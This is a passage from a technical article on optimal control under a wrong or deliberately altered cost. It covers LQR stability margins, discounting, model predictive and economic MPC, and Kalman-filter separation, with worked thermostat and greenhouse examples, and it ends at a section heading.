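Discrete time weakens the guarantee as well. For x⁺ = 2x + u with both weights equal to 1, the optimal gain is 1.62, and the loop is stable for gains between 1 and 3. The actuator can therefore deliver between 62% and 185% of the intended input, but delivering only half would make the loop unstable.

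Tsitsiklis and Athans (1983), in *Guaranteed Robustness Properties of Multivariable, Nonlinear, Stochastic Optimal Regulators*, extend the continuous-time margins to nonlinear systems. The dynamics must be linear in the input and the penalty on the input must be quadratic, but the penalty on the state can have almost any shape, provided the value function is smooth and positive away from the target. Each input channel then tolerates any gain from half its nominal value upward, or a phase shift of up to 60°. They obtain the same margins for noisy systems under average cost, where stability means that no path goes to infinity.

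Their paper also gives a case where the form of the specified cost affects the guarantee. If the penalty on the input is u²ᵐ instead of u², the guaranteed tolerance for lost gain shrinks from one half to 1/(2m), so a fourth-power penalty allows a loss of only 25%. A designer who picks a steep penalty to keep the inputs small therefore gets a weaker robustness guarantee, whether or not the penalty matches the true cost.

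All of these margins assume the controller measures the whole state, and using an estimator can remove them, as a later section describes. They also concern errors at the actuator. For an error elsewhere in the model, such as a wrong coefficient for a magnetic levitation rig, the MIT notes suggest adding the affected signals to the cost.

### An unstable motion that the cost leaves out

Detectability fails in the runaway system when q is exactly zero. The specified cost is then u², as in the earlier example from Zanon and Bemporad, and the optimal policy is to do nothing. If the true weights are both 1, the regret is infinite.

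A very small positive weight avoids this. With q = 0.000001, the optimal gain is at most 1.50002, the deviation halves at each step, and the true cost from x = 1 is 4.33, which is 2% above the minimum. Adding a millionth of x² to the specified cost is therefore enough to replace an unstable controller with a nearly optimal one.

The jump comes from the infinite horizon. Over any fixed number of steps, the penalty for doing nothing tends to zero along with q. But the deviation doubles at each step, so the penalty quadruples, and for any positive q the total eventually exceeds the cost of stabilising the system, which is about 3 from x = 1. With q at a millionth, this happens by the twelfth step. Reducing q delays this point, but only q = 0 prevents it.

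The Riccati equation gives another view of the same jump. For this system it reduces to

P² − (3 + q)P − q = 0.

When q is positive, one solution is a little above 3 and the other is slightly negative. A sum of nonnegative costs can't be negative, so only the solution near 3 can be the value function, and its gain stabilises the system. When q reaches zero, the negative solution becomes zero, which is admissible. Because it is the smaller solution, it is now the true minimum, with gain 0. The other solution is P = 3, which Bertsekas shows is the lowest cost attainable by a linear controller that stabilises the system. He also proves a general version for nonlinear problems. If one adds a penalty on being away from the target and shrinks it to zero, the optimal cost tends to the best cost among stable policies, which can be higher than the overall minimum.

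The software may determine which of the two an engineer gets. Value iteration computes P by repeating P ← 4P/(1 + P). Each repetition lengthens the horizon by one step, and the initial P is the penalty on the final state. If P starts at zero, it stays there, but if it starts at 0.01, it passes 2.98 after eight rounds and converges to 3. The same ambiguity arises when a program learns the value function by fitting it to the Bellman equation, since P = 0 and P = 3 both satisfy the equation exactly.

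So a zero weight isn't always a mistake. The MIT notes recommend it for the levitation rig, as "expensive control", because the stabilising solution gives the controller that holds the magnet up with the least effort. The engineer requires stability separately instead of relying on the cost to ensure it. With the resulting gain multiplied by three, the phase margin is slightly above 80°, compared with about 70° for a design that places the eigenvalues by hand and less than 30° for a simple proportional-derivative controller, at comparable peak inputs.

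The failure is harder to notice in a larger system. For example, two copies of x⁺ = 2x + u might run side by side, each with its own input, under a cost that penalises both inputs but only one of the states. The penalised state settles as predicted and the logged cost matches the forecast exactly, while the other state doubles at every step until, in practice, it reaches some hardware limit. In a model with forty states, an engineer could easily leave the one that matters out of the cost. Putting a small weight on every state is a simple safeguard.

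### Discounting

Reinforcement learning usually discounts, and there a small positive weight is no longer enough. With a discount factor γ the Bellman equation becomes V(x) = ĉ(x, u) + γV(x⁺), so the change in V along the closed loop is

V(x⁺) − V(x) = [(1 − γ)V(x) − ĉ(x, u)]/γ.

The value function V falls only when the cost of the current step exceeds (1 − γ)V(x), where γ is the discount factor. Optimality guarantees only a weaker property. According to *Discounted LQR* (de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025), V is a Lyapunov function for an imaginary system in which every step multiplies the state by an extra √γ. With γ = 0.4, the real system's deviation may therefore grow by as much as 58% per step and still have a finite discounted cost.

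The table gives the factor by which each step multiplies the deviation in the system x⁺ = 2x + u, with an input weight of 1. The system is unstable if this factor is above 1.

| Specified state weight | Factor without discounting | Factor with γ = 0.4 | Stable if γ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 1.18 | 0.48 |
| 0.000001 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
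| 0 | 2 | 2 | never |

With a state weight of 1, V(x) is 3.27x² and a step costs 2.28x², which is more than 0.6V(x) = 1.96x², so V falls. With a weight of 0.1, V(x) is 1.74x² and a step costs 0.78x², which is less than 0.6V(x) = 1.05x², so V rises. Without discounting, the same error in the weight would raise the true cost by less than 2%. For this system the loop is stable exactly when γ is above 1/(2 + q), so the more the designer understates the state weight, the larger γ must be to keep the loop stable.

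Whether the instability counts as a loss depends on the true cost. If the designer really does discount at 0.4 and the true weights are 1 and 1, the controller designed with a weight of 0.1 has a true cost of 3.77, which is 15% above the optimum of 3.27. But if the designer discounts only because the learning algorithm requires it, and cares about the distant future as much as the present, the regret is infinite. A bound on discounted regret can therefore be small even when the state diverges.

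Discounting can even destabilise a system that would have settled by itself. De Brusse and colleagues give an example with two states, one input and a positive-definite cost. Without control, the system is stable, with eigenvalues of ±0.97. Under the optimal controller, it is stable for γ below 0.02 and above 0.12, and unstable in between. At γ = 0 the cost counts only the present step, so the controller does nothing and the system settles. With a slightly larger γ, acting lowers the discounted cost, but later costs still have too little weight to ensure stability. Raising γ therefore doesn't always improve stability.

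The main general result is in Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues (2017), *Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost*. For nonlinear systems, they assume that the controller can steer the state to the target at a reasonable cost and that every deviation shows up in the specified cost. They then prove "semiglobal practical" stability. This means that for any bounded region of starting points and any small neighbourhood of the target, every run that starts in the region will reach the neighbourhood if γ is close enough to 1. The state may not converge to the target itself, although stronger assumptions give stronger forms of stability. In LQR, as de Brusse and colleagues recall, full stability holds once γ is close enough to 1.

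Benahmed and colleagues show that the loop is stable for γ above 1 − a/b if the specified cost of a step is at least a times some measure of the state and the value function is at most b times the same measure. In one of their examples, a three-state model of a vehicle that can't move sideways can reach the target from anywhere at a total cost of at most 4.4 times the current state cost, so any γ above 17/22, about 0.77, guarantees stability. The bound is conservative. For x⁺ = 2x + u, it requires γ above 0.76 when the state weight is 1 and above 0.97 when the weight is 0.1, while the actual limits are 0.33 and 0.48. It still shows that a low weight on deviations relative to the cost of removing them calls for a long horizon.

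De Brusse and colleagues give less conservative stability conditions for LQR. In their two-state example, requiring V to fall at every step certifies stability only for γ ≥ 0.97. Their new sufficient condition, which doesn't require V to be a Lyapunov function, certifies it for γ ≥ 0.30. They also obtain an exact condition by adding to V a quadratic term that may be negative in some directions. These conditions are useful when a program has learned V from data and the engineer wants to use V as a certificate. If the matrices A and B are known, the engineer can check stability without them by computing the eigenvalues of A − BK.

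Other work doesn't assume that the optimiser has finished. De Brusse, Postoyan and colleagues (2024) prove stability in *Policy iteration for discrete-time systems with discounted costs* for controllers produced by policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, even when the initial policy isn't stabilising. *Value iteration with stopping criterion* (2026) treats value iteration that ends after finitely many rounds. For noisy systems, Moldenhauer, Nešić and colleagues (2025) prove recurrence in *Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost*. Recurrence roughly means that the state keeps returning to a neighbourhood of the target. Again, γ is the parameter to adjust.

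Controllers that discount the future very quickly have no stability guarantee. *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (2025) shows that in continuous-time discounted LQR, at most one solution of the Bellman equation gives a stable loop, and that this solution exists only if the discounting is slow enough. The runaway system behaves the same way. At γ = 0.4 and zero state weight, its Riccati equation has the solutions P = 0 and P = 1.5. These multiply the state by 2 and 1.25 per step, respectively, so neither is stable.

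If γ has to stay small, the designer can impose stability separately. De Brusse and colleagues search for the stabilising gain closest to the optimal one, which raises the discounted cost by less than 0.1% in their example. Another of their methods, which minimises an upper bound on the cost, raises it by up to 30%. They also modify policy iteration by mixing each improved gain with enough of the previous one to keep the loop stable.

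For x⁺ = 2x + u with γ = 0.4 and a specified weight of 0.1, the optimal gain is 0.82 and the closest stabilising gains lie just above 1. Raising the gain to just above 1 increases the specified cost by about 5%, from 1.74 to 1.83, but if the true weight is 1, it lowers the true discounted cost from 3.77 to 3.33. In that case, requiring stability partly corrects the error in the weight. This won't always happen, but the designer's wish for a system that doesn't diverge is information about the true cost that the specified cost left out.

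### Stable at the wrong place

So far the specified and true costs have had the same target. Suppose someone sets the thermostat to 22 °C when the occupants want 20 °C. With x still measured from 20 °C, the specified cost is (x − 2)² + u², the gain is 0.62 as before, and V(x) = 1.62(x − 2)². All four steps of the stability proof still hold. Starting from 20 °C, the room warms to 21.24, 21.71 and 21.89 °C and settles at 22 °C. V falls at every step, while the true cost, which includes the heater's effort, rises from about 1.5 in the first step towards a steady 4 per step.

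The continuous-time version of this thermostat has all the LQR margins. Its heater can lose nearly half its power or respond with a considerable lag, and the room will still settle at 22 °C. If the occupants open a window for a minute, the thermostat will bring the room back to 22 °C. Robustness keeps the system at the target in the cost even if that target is wrong, so disturbances are less likely to mask the mistake or undo it. Similarly, the agent in the three-state loop of Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy reaches the instrumental goal and stays there permanently.

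A wrong target temperature is easy to detect if someone knows the right one and can measure the room's temperature, because one run shows where it settles. An error in the weights affects how the room reaches that temperature, and is harder to judge by eye but usually less harmful.

### What the proof is worth to the designer

A stability proof is unusual among the guarantees in optimal control because the designer can check all of its assumptions. They concern the model, the specified weights and the discount factor, so the designer doesn't need to know the true cost. This helps explain why control engineers are comfortable treating Q and R as tuning parameters. As long as the weights stay positive and the cost covers everything unstable in the system, every setting they try on a good model with full measurements will bring the system to rest. Reinforcement learning has put less emphasis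 on stability. *Stability analysis of discrete-time finite-horizon discounted optimal control* notes that the literature on discounted costs mostly concentrates on optimality and "largely ignores stability".

But stability describes only the long run. The two-state system of de Brusse and colleagues is stable without control, yet from the state (1, 0) its second component reaches 3.88 one step later. If the true cost includes damage whenever that component exceeds 2, the system incurs that damage even though its state eventually returns to zero.

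Stability also says nothing directly about regret. A comparison of ratios does, and it works for quadratic costs, where the uniform error ε was infinite. Suppose that in every state and for every input the true cost is at most κ₁ times the specified cost, and the specified cost is at most κ₂ times the true one. With π̂ optimal for ĉ and π* optimal for c,

J(π̂; c) ≤ κ₁J(π̂; ĉ) ≤ κ₁J(π*; ĉ) ≤ κ₁κ₂J(π*; c).

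For the occupants who mind cold four times as much as heat, κ₁ is 4 and κ₂ is 1. Their total cost with the ordinary thermostat is therefore at most four times the lowest attainable, however cold the room is at the start. This bound can be very loose. When the specified state weight in the runaway system is 0.1 instead of 1, the bound allows a factor of 10, but the actual loss without discounting is under 2%.

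The bound is more informative about when the controller fails badly. If the specified cost gives an unstable state no weight, it is zero where the true cost is not, and no finite κ₁ exists. The same happens at 22 °C, where the thermostat's specified cost is zero but the occupants' cost is not. There is also no finite κ₁ when the controller discounts future costs and the designer does not, because the ratio of specified cost to true cost approaches zero for distant steps. A designer who knows where the true cost is zero, and roughly how fast it grows away from there, can choose a specified cost with a finite κ₁. This takes much less knowledge than getting the weights right.

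## Predictive controllers and costs that are wrong on purpose

Engineers sometimes know the true cost and still make the controller minimise something else. They do this routinely in model predictive control (MPC), which, according to Faulwasser, Grüne and Müller, in *Economic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, had its first applications in the petrochemical industry in the 1970s. At every time step an MPC controller measures the state, uses a model to plan the next N inputs, applies only the first input and then plans again. The plan minimises

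ℓ(x₀, u₀) + ℓ(x₁, u₁) + … + ℓ(x_{N−1}, u_{N−1}) + V_f(x_N),

subject to any limits on the inputs and states. N is the horizon, ℓ the stage cost and V_f the terminal cost.

The stage cost ℓ and the terminal cost both usually differ from the true cost. The owner of a chemical plant cares about fuel, feedstock and product, but traditionally a separate program turns the economics into a set point, and ℓ penalises the distance from it. The terminal cost stands in for all costs after the horizon. It would be exact if it were the value function, but for most systems nobody can compute that function.

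### The cost beyond the horizon

In the heated room, where x⁺ = x + u and each step costs x² + u², the exact terminal cost is 1.618x². With it, every horizon N gives the LQR thermostat. Without a terminal cost, the objective for N = 1 includes the heating term u² but not the resulting temperature, so the thermostat never turns the heater on. With N = 2 the gain is 0.5, and with N = 3 it is 0.6, close to the optimal 0.618.

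The table gives the resulting increase in the true average cost. The wrong model in the last two columns is x⁺ = 1.2x + u, which overstates how long a deviation lasts.

| Horizon N | Right model, no terminal cost | Wrong model, exact terminal cost | Wrong model, no terminal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unbounded | 2.6% | unbounded |
| 2 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 0.06% |
| 3 | 0.06% | 5.1% | 3.4% |
| infinite | 0 | 5.2% | 5.2% |

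With the right model, each extra step in the horizon cuts the loss by a factor of about 47, so a bad terminal cost soon has little effect. With the wrong model and an exact terminal cost, a longer horizon increases the loss, because the planner applies the wrong model more times before it reaches the terminal cost. In the last column, two errors nearly cancel at N = 2, because ignoring the future makes the thermostat too passive and the wrong model makes it too aggressive.

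Shi, Tsiamis and De Schutter (2026), in *Suboptimality Analysis of Receding-Horizon Quadratic Control With Unknown Linear Systems*, prove general bounds for this trade-off. Let ε be the error in the terminal weight matrix. If the model is right, and ε is small enough or N large enough, the excess cost is at most a constant times

ε²(1 − β)^{2(N−1)},

where β is the smallest eigenvalue of Q divided by the largest eigenvalue of the Riccati solution P. This rate applies once N exceeds the controllability index, which is the number of steps the inputs need to steer the state anywhere. For shorter horizons the guaranteed rate is slower. In the room the bound shrinks about sevenfold with each step, so it understates how quickly the loss disappears.

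When the model is wrong too, their bound is lowest either at N = 1 or as N goes to infinity. A short horizon is better if the terminal cost is accurate relative to the model, and a long one is better otherwise. They simulated 25 controllers for random systems with ten states. Most did best at one of the two extremes, though a few did best at N = 2 or 3, as the thermostat in the last column did. The cost of every controller was nearly constant once N exceeded the controllability index of 5, so an engineer who wants an infinite horizon can often use a short one instead.

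The terminal error also matters when the controller learns its model while running. With a fixed horizon, Shi and colleagues bound the regret after T steps by a term proportional to T plus a term of order √T (up to logarithmic factors). The first term comes from the terminal error, which better data on the dynamics cannot remove. If the horizon grows with the logarithm of time, only the √T term remains.

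Input limits complicate the analysis. Liu, Shi and De Schutter (2024), in *Stability and Performance Analysis of Model Predictive Control of Uncertain Linear Systems*, study controllers with such limits and no terminal cost. They bound the true total cost by

[(1 + α)V + β′] / (1 − ξ − η),

where V is the lowest attainable cost. The number η comes from the finite horizon and remains even if the model is perfect. The other three, α, β′ and ξ, come from the model error, and in their two-state simulation they grow with the horizon.

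All these results take the stage cost to be correct. They also leave out a reason to make the terminal cost wrong deliberately. The usual stability proof for MPC shifts the previous plan by one step and adds one more input at the end. The value of the plan then falls at each step, provided that in every state x where a plan may end some input u satisfies

V_f(x⁺) + ℓ(x, u) ≤ V_f(x).

For V_f = px² in the room, this condition holds exactly when p is at least 1.618, so the proof requires a terminal cost that is right or too high. Setting p = 10 raises the true cost by 14% at N = 1 but by only 0.3% at N = 2. A terminal cost that is too low can still work, as p = 1 does here, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

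### Minimising the operating cost directly

Economic MPC drops the set-point penalty and uses the true operating cost as ℓ. A small greenhouse shows what this does to the stability proof. Let x be its temperature above the outside air, and suppose half of that leaks away at each step, so x⁺ = x/2 + u. Heating costs u² and the crop earns 4x − x²/4, which gives

ℓ(x, u) = u² + x²/4 − 4x.

The best steady state is x = 4 with u = 2, for a profit of 8 per step. At x = 8 with the heater off, the profit in that step is 16, but this can't be sustained because the temperature falls to 4 by the next step.

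Suppose every plan has to end at the best steady state (x_s, u_s). Shifting the plan and adding one step there shows that

V_N(x⁺) ≤ V_N(x) − ℓ(x, u) + ℓ(x_s, u_s),

where V_N(x) is the cost of the best plan from x. A tracking cost is zero at the set point and positive elsewhere, so V_N must fall. In the greenhouse at x = 8 the step costs 8 less than the steady state does, and the inequality allows V_N to rise by 8. The Lyapunov argument no longer works, although nothing has gone wrong with the controller.

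What restores the proof is a property called strict dissipativity. It requires a storage function λ of the state such that, for all permitted x and u,

λ(x⁺) − λ(x) ≤ ℓ(x, u) − ℓ(x_s, u_s) − α(distance from (x, u) to (x_s, u_s)),

where α is zero at zero and increases from there. In the greenhouse, λ(x) = 4x works. One can think of it as the value of the stored heat. The step from x = 8 to x = 4 earns 8 more than steady operation but uses up heat worth 16.

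Moving λ to the other side of the inequality gives the rotated cost,

ℓ(x, u) − ℓ(x_s, u_s) + λ(x) − λ(x⁺),

which for the greenhouse is (u − 2)² + (x − 4)²/4. This is zero at the steady state and positive everywhere else. Over a plan of N steps, the λ terms cancel except for λ(x₀) − λ(x_N), just as they do in potential-based shaping with potential −λ and no discounting. The starting state is given and the final state is fixed, so both costs have the same optimal plan. (If the final state is free, the engineer must also add λ to the terminal cost.) The usual stability proof therefore applies to the rotated cost, and its conclusion holds for the controller that minimises ℓ.

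*On Average Performance and Stability of Economic Model Predictive Control* (Angeli, Amrit and Rawlings, 2012) proved stability in this way for plans that end at the best steady state. The closed loop converges to it from every state where a feasible plan exists, provided λ and V_N are continuous there. Faulwasser and colleagues point out that the engineer needs to know x_s in advance but not λ, which can be hard to find for a nonlinear system. *Analysis of Stability and Performance of Economic Model Predictive Control* (2026) extends the argument to systems with a set of optimal steady states and proves convergence to that set.

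The rotated cost also shows when a tracking cost is harmless. A greenhouse controller that tracks x = 4 and u = 2 with weights of 1/4 and 1 minimises exactly the rotated cost, so it has no regret. With equal weights, it loses about 0.5 in total when the greenhouse starts at x = 8, which is little compared with a profit of 8 per step. With a target of x = 8, where the crop earns most, heating uses up all the revenue and the loss is 8 at every step. As with the thermostat set to 22 °C, the target matters far more than the weights, unless disturbances keep the greenhouse away from its steady state most of the time.

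### When the best operation isn't steady

Some systems aren't dissipative because steady operation isn't optimal for them. Suppose the state is simply the previous input, x⁺ = u, with u between −1 and 1, and a step costs xu. The best steady state is zero, which costs 0 per step, but alternating between 1 and −1 costs −1 per step. No storage function can make this system dissipative, because the rotated costs must all be nonnegative, yet over a full cycle the λ terms cancel and the rotated costs add up to −2. With a horizon of three or more, an economic MPC controller whose plans must end at zero still alternates forever, because it always replans before reaching the end of a plan.

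Even when stability is lost, the average true cost over a long run is at most ℓ(x_s, u_s), as long as V_N stays bounded. This follows from summing the inequality for V_N and requires neither dissipativity nor convergence. A tracking controller that holds the system at the best steady state has an average cost of exactly ℓ(x_s, u_s), so losing stability does not leave the owner worse off on average.

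Faulwasser and colleagues report that, under a mild controllability condition, dissipativity is also necessary for steady operation to be optimal. They illustrate the failure with a reactor that turns one chemical into a desired product and a waste product, where maximising the desired product need not lead to a steady state. In *Enforcing Convergence in Nonlinear Economic MPC*, Angeli, Amrit and Rawlings observe that unsteady operation may be acceptable in a chemical reactor but undesirable elsewhere, and propose ways to enforce convergence with some loss of average performance. A constraint on averages can make the state converge without making the steady state stable. *Convergent Economic Model Predictive Control through parameter-varying storage functions for dissipativity* (2022) achieves both convergence and stability by imposing a dissipativity condition as a constraint on the controller.

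An owner who wants convergence even though it costs money presumably cares about something that ℓ leaves out, such as wear on the valves, which would mean that ℓ isn't the true cost.

### A wrong cost that makes up for a wrong model

So far the reasons for using a wrong cost have been convenience and ease of proof. There is a stronger one. Gros and Zanon (2019), in *Data-driven Economic NMPC using Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a controller with a wrong model can follow the truly optimal policy if someone alters its cost in the right way. Let V be the value function of the real system under the true cost c, s′ the real next state and ŝ′ the next state that the model predicts. The altered stage cost is

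ĉ(s, a) = c(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − γE[V(ŝ′)],

and the terminal cost is V.

The proof is easy for a one-step horizon. The planner adds γE[V(ŝ′)] to ĉ and the two terms with ŝ′ cancel, so the planner minimises c(s, a) + γE[V(s′)], as the Bellman equation requires. For longer horizons, the sum telescopes to the same expression for the first action plus, for each later step of the plan, the amount by which the planned action is worse than the best one. These amounts are never negative, and they are all zero under the optimal policy.

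The theorem doesn't limit how wrong the model may be. Its main condition is that V has a finite expected value at every state the model predicts under the optimal policy. This condition fails, for example, if the model predicts that the optimal policy would break a hard constraint. Dropping the terminal cost and letting the horizon go to infinity also requires γᴺE[V(ŝ_N)] to go to zero, which is a kind of stability condition on the model.

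In the room with the wrong model x⁺ = 1.2x + u, the altered cost is

0.288x² − 0.647xu + u².

The model overestimates how long a deviation lasts, and the altered cost compensates by penalizing deviations less. With the true cost and an infinite horizon, this model raised the average cost by 5.2%, but with the altered cost there is no increase.

Gros and Zanon also show how the infinite-horizon version can fail. In the room with an input weight of 2, the optimal gain is 0.5. If deviations double at each step in the model, the altered weight on x² is −5. With a gain of 0.5, deviations in the model grow by half at each step, so the extra condition fails. Solving the infinite-horizon problem for a controller that stabilises the model gives a gain of 4/3, which in the real room costs about 2.6 times the minimum. With a finite horizon and V as the terminal cost, the gain is still 0.5.

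This is circular as a practical recipe, because writing down ĉ requires V and the real transition probabilities, and anyone who has those can find the optimal policy without MPC. Gros and Zanon acknowledge the need for the true dynamics, and also that in most realistic cases no setting of a controller's adjustable parameters reproduces ĉ exactly. The theorem is useful because it shows that a good cost exists for a bad model, so it is reasonable to search for one.

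### Costs for planners with limits

Changing the cost can also correct for a short horizon. The thermostat with N = 1 and no terminal cost never heats, but adding V(x⁺) − V(x) to its stage cost, with V(x) = 1.618x², makes it optimal. This is potential-based shaping. It would not change the behavior of a planner with an unlimited horizon, but it makes a one-step planner account exactly for the costs beyond its horizon.

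Sorg, Singh and Lewis made the general argument in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010). They distinguish the designer's reward, which measures how well the agent serves its purpose, from the reward the agent maximises, which the designer can choose. An agent with unlimited abilities can use the designer's reward. But they found that agents with various computational limits could do better on the designer's reward by maximising a different one.

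A designer can also choose a wrong discount factor on purpose. Suppose a factory can pay 10 for an upgrade that saves 0.2 per step, and the true γ is 0.99. The upgrade has a 5% chance of failing for good at each step, so it is worth only about 3.4. The factory's model leaves out this risk, which makes the upgrade appear to be worth 0.2/0.01 = 20, so a planner that uses the true γ buys it. A planner that uses γ = 0.95 values it at 4 and correctly declines. Lowering the discount factor has the same effect as assuming that whatever the plan relies on may stop at any time. If the upgrade really were permanent, the planner with γ = 0.95 would miss a net gain of 10.

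Jiang, Kulesza, Singh and Lewis analysed this trade-off for models estimated from data in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015). One term in their bound on the loss grows as the planning discount factor falls below the true one, and another grows as the planning discount factor rises. The second term reflects a form of overfitting. With a longer effective horizon, more policies are optimal under some possible model, so errors in the estimated model can lead the planner to a wider range of wrong policies. More data shrinks this term, and the best planning discount factor rises towards the true one.

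### The true cost comes back through tuning

These results are a serious objection to the idea that a controller should always minimise the true cost. If the set of candidate costs includes the true cost, and the designer picks whichever candidate leads to the lowest true cost in operation, the result can't be worse than using the true cost itself. But the designer must still specify the true cost and measure it in operation to compare the candidates, even if the controller plans with a different one.

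Engineers who tune Q and R by trial and error already work this way. Zanon and Bemporad also mention semi-automatic tuning methods for MPC. Some optimize a numerical criterion, while others ask a person which of two results they prefer. These preferences can reflect parts of the true cost that nobody has written down.

Gros and Zanon use reinforcement learning to tune the cost, the constraints and parts of the model from data. They tested this on a simulated evaporator, a standard case in process control, where the operating cost covers steam, cooling water and pumping, and the product's concentration should stay above 25%. They started from a controller whose cost was already based on the plant's economics but computed for a model without disturbances. Tuning lowered the cost by about 7%, mainly by keeping the concentration higher so that disturbances pushed it below the limit less often.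 When they removed the disturbances, so that the model was exact, tuning left the parameters almost unchanged. That is what one would expect if the altered cost was making up for the wrong model. (Since both controllers were economic, the 7% doesn't measure the gain over tracking a set point.)

The other results give less support for changing the cost alone. In a linear example, learning did best when it could also change the model, even though the learned model didn't match the real system. With the model fixed, learning helped mostly by tightening the constraints and didn't reach the same performance. In the evaporator example, learning improved a controller that started with a naive, equally weighted cost, but the parameters hadn't converged after 100,000 samples. The method doesn't guarantee a global optimum, and its stability guarantee applies to the model rather than the real process.

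Measuring performance can take a lot of data even in the simplest case. The thermostat with N = 2 and no terminal cost has an average cost 3% above the optimum. An engineer comparing it with the LQR thermostat would need about 27,500 steps from each to detect the difference at two standard errors, using separate logs with independent noise. With a good model, the engineer could calculate the same difference without any data.

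Tuning also can't correct an error in the measure it uses. If the tuning program scores each setting by the logged x² + u², perfect tuning will produce a thermostat that targets 20 °C, however wrong the initial model is, and occupants who mind cold more than heat will still be too cold. To find the warmer target that suits them, the program would need a score that penalizes cold more heavily, or feedback from the occupants.

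## Separating estimation from control under the wrong cost

The results so far on stability margins and predictive controllers assume that the controller measures the whole state. When it relies on an estimator instead, an error in the specified cost might distort the estimate as well as the action. In the LQG problem, errors in Q and R do not affect the estimator, but this depends on assumptions about both the cost and the system.

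### Three meanings of separation

Engineers use the word "separation" for several claims that require different assumptions.

| Claim | Cost | System |
|---|---|---|
| The conditional distribution of the state is all the information the controller needs | any sum of stage costs | almost any |
| The conditional mean is enough, and the estimator doesn't depend on the cost | any sum of stage costs | linear with Gaussian noise |
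| The controller can treat the conditional mean as the true state | quadratic | linear, with inputs that don't affect the accuracy of the estimate |

The conditional distribution, or belief, gives the probability of each possible state given all past measurements and inputs. According to *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control*, one can treat the belief as the state of a new, fully observed decision process, where the cost of an action is the average of c(x, u) over the belief. Bayes' rule updates the belief using the transition probabilities, the measurement noise and the past inputs, but not the cost. A designer who later replaces ĉ with a better cost can therefore keep the same belief and change only the policy. For most systems, however, no finite list of numbers describes the belief.

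For a linear system with Gaussian noise, the belief about the state is a normal distribution with mean x̂. Its covariance doesn't depend on the measurements or the inputs, so the engineer can compute it in advance. An optimal controller then needs only x̂ from the sensors, whatever the stage cost, although the control law may be a complicated function of x̂. Wonham proved a continuous-time theorem of this kind in 1968. Derpich and Yüksel (2022) recount in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited* that his proof covered only control laws that satisfy a Lipschitz condition, and that Lindquist later proved a more general theorem.

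Certainty equivalence is a stronger claim, and it is the one that needs a quadratic cost. Herbert Simon proved a version in 1956. Theil (1957), in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*, gave conditions under which the best first action is the one a planner would choose after replacing every uncertain quantity with its mean. A single decision shows why. Suppose the room's temperature deviation x has mean x̂ and variance s², and the cost after heating is (x + u)² + u². The expected cost is

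(x̂ + u)² + u² + s².

The uncertainty adds s² to the expected cost whatever the controller does, so the best input is −x̂/2, just as if x were known to equal x̂. The problem therefore splits into two steps, as QuantEcon's economics lecture *Certainty Equivalence* describes. The optimisation step uses only preferences and technology (the cost and the controlled dynamics), and the forecasting step uses only the environment.

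Over several steps, the argument also requires that the current input doesn't affect the variance of later estimates. When it does, the input has what control theorists call a dual effect, because it both steers the system and changes what the sensors reveal. Suppose a thermostat's sensor shows only whether the room is above or below 20 °C. If the temperature is normally distributed around 20 °C, a reading reduces its variance by 64% on average. If the mean is one standard deviation above 20 °C, the reduction is only 44%. Bringing the temperature close to 20 °C therefore makes readings more informative. How far the controller should go to do this depends on Q and R, so errors in these weights also affect how much it learns.

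Bar-Shalom and Tse argued in 1974 that, for linear dynamics and quadratic cost, certainty equivalence holds for all weights if and only if the inputs have no dual effect. Derpich and Yüksel found an error in the "only if" part. Their counterexample uses a sensor like this one, with the state initially centred on the switching point. The certainty-equivalent action is to do nothing, which also makes the next reading as informative as possible. They also point out that, with linear measurements and a quadratic cost, separation still applies under non-Gaussian noise, though the best estimate is then a nonlinear function of the measurements.

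### An error in the weights stays in the gain

For linear systems with Gaussian noise, the Kalman filter computes x̂. Suppose the sensors give y = Cx + v, and let Σ_w and Σ_v be the covariances of the disturbance w and the measurement noise v. With M for the covariance of the error before a measurement and Y for the covariance after it, the filter's gain G comes from

G = MCᵀ(CMCᵀ + Σ_v)⁻¹,  Y = M − GCM,  next M = AYAᵀ + Σ_w.

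At each step the filter predicts the state and then corrects the prediction by adding G times the difference between the actual and predicted measurements. Neither Q nor R appears in these equations.

The filter also doesn't depend on which estimation errors the designer considers important. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Kalman Filter* derives it by minimising a weighted squared error and finds that the weighting matrix drops out. The same filter gives the best estimate of every part of the state, so weighting the wrong part doesn't change the estimate.

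In the heated room, let both noises have variance 1. The filter equations then give M = 1.618 and G = 0.618, the same numbers as P and K, because estimation and control lead to Riccati equations of the same form. If the true weights are Q = R = 1 and the controller uses u = −Kx̂, the true average cost is

1.618 + 0.618 + 2.618 (K − 0.618)² Var(x̂).

The first term is the lowest cost with a perfect thermometer, and the second is the price of the estimation error. Only the third term depends on K. If the designer specifies R = 2 instead of 1, K falls to 0.5, the filter stays the same and the cost rises from 2.236 to 2.285. This loss of 0.049 is exactly what the same mistake cost with a perfect thermometer. (In systems where deviations grow or shrink by themselves, the two losses can differ, but both are of order ε² for small errors in the weights.)

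Separation doesn't extend to the choice of sensors. In this room, each unit of estimation variance adds Q to the cost at each step. If the specified cost is exactly one tenth of the true cost, the optimal policy is the same, but the designer undervalues a better thermometer by a factor of ten and may decide not to buy it.

Discounting can also affect the estimator if the filter gain must be constant. *Optimal controller/observer gains of discounted-cost LQG systems* (Bijl and Schön, 2019) derives the best constant gain for a discounted cost. Take the continuous-time room with unit noises and an initial estimate whose error variance is 5. The best constant gain is 1 without discounting. Discounting the cost by a factor e⁻ᵗ raises it to 2, because the early period, when the initial error is still large, matters more. The gain of a time-varying Kalman filter starts at 5 and falls towards 1,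 whatever the discounting. Q and R affect neither filter, but an error in the discount factor would affect the constant-gain one.

### When the true cost isn't quadratic

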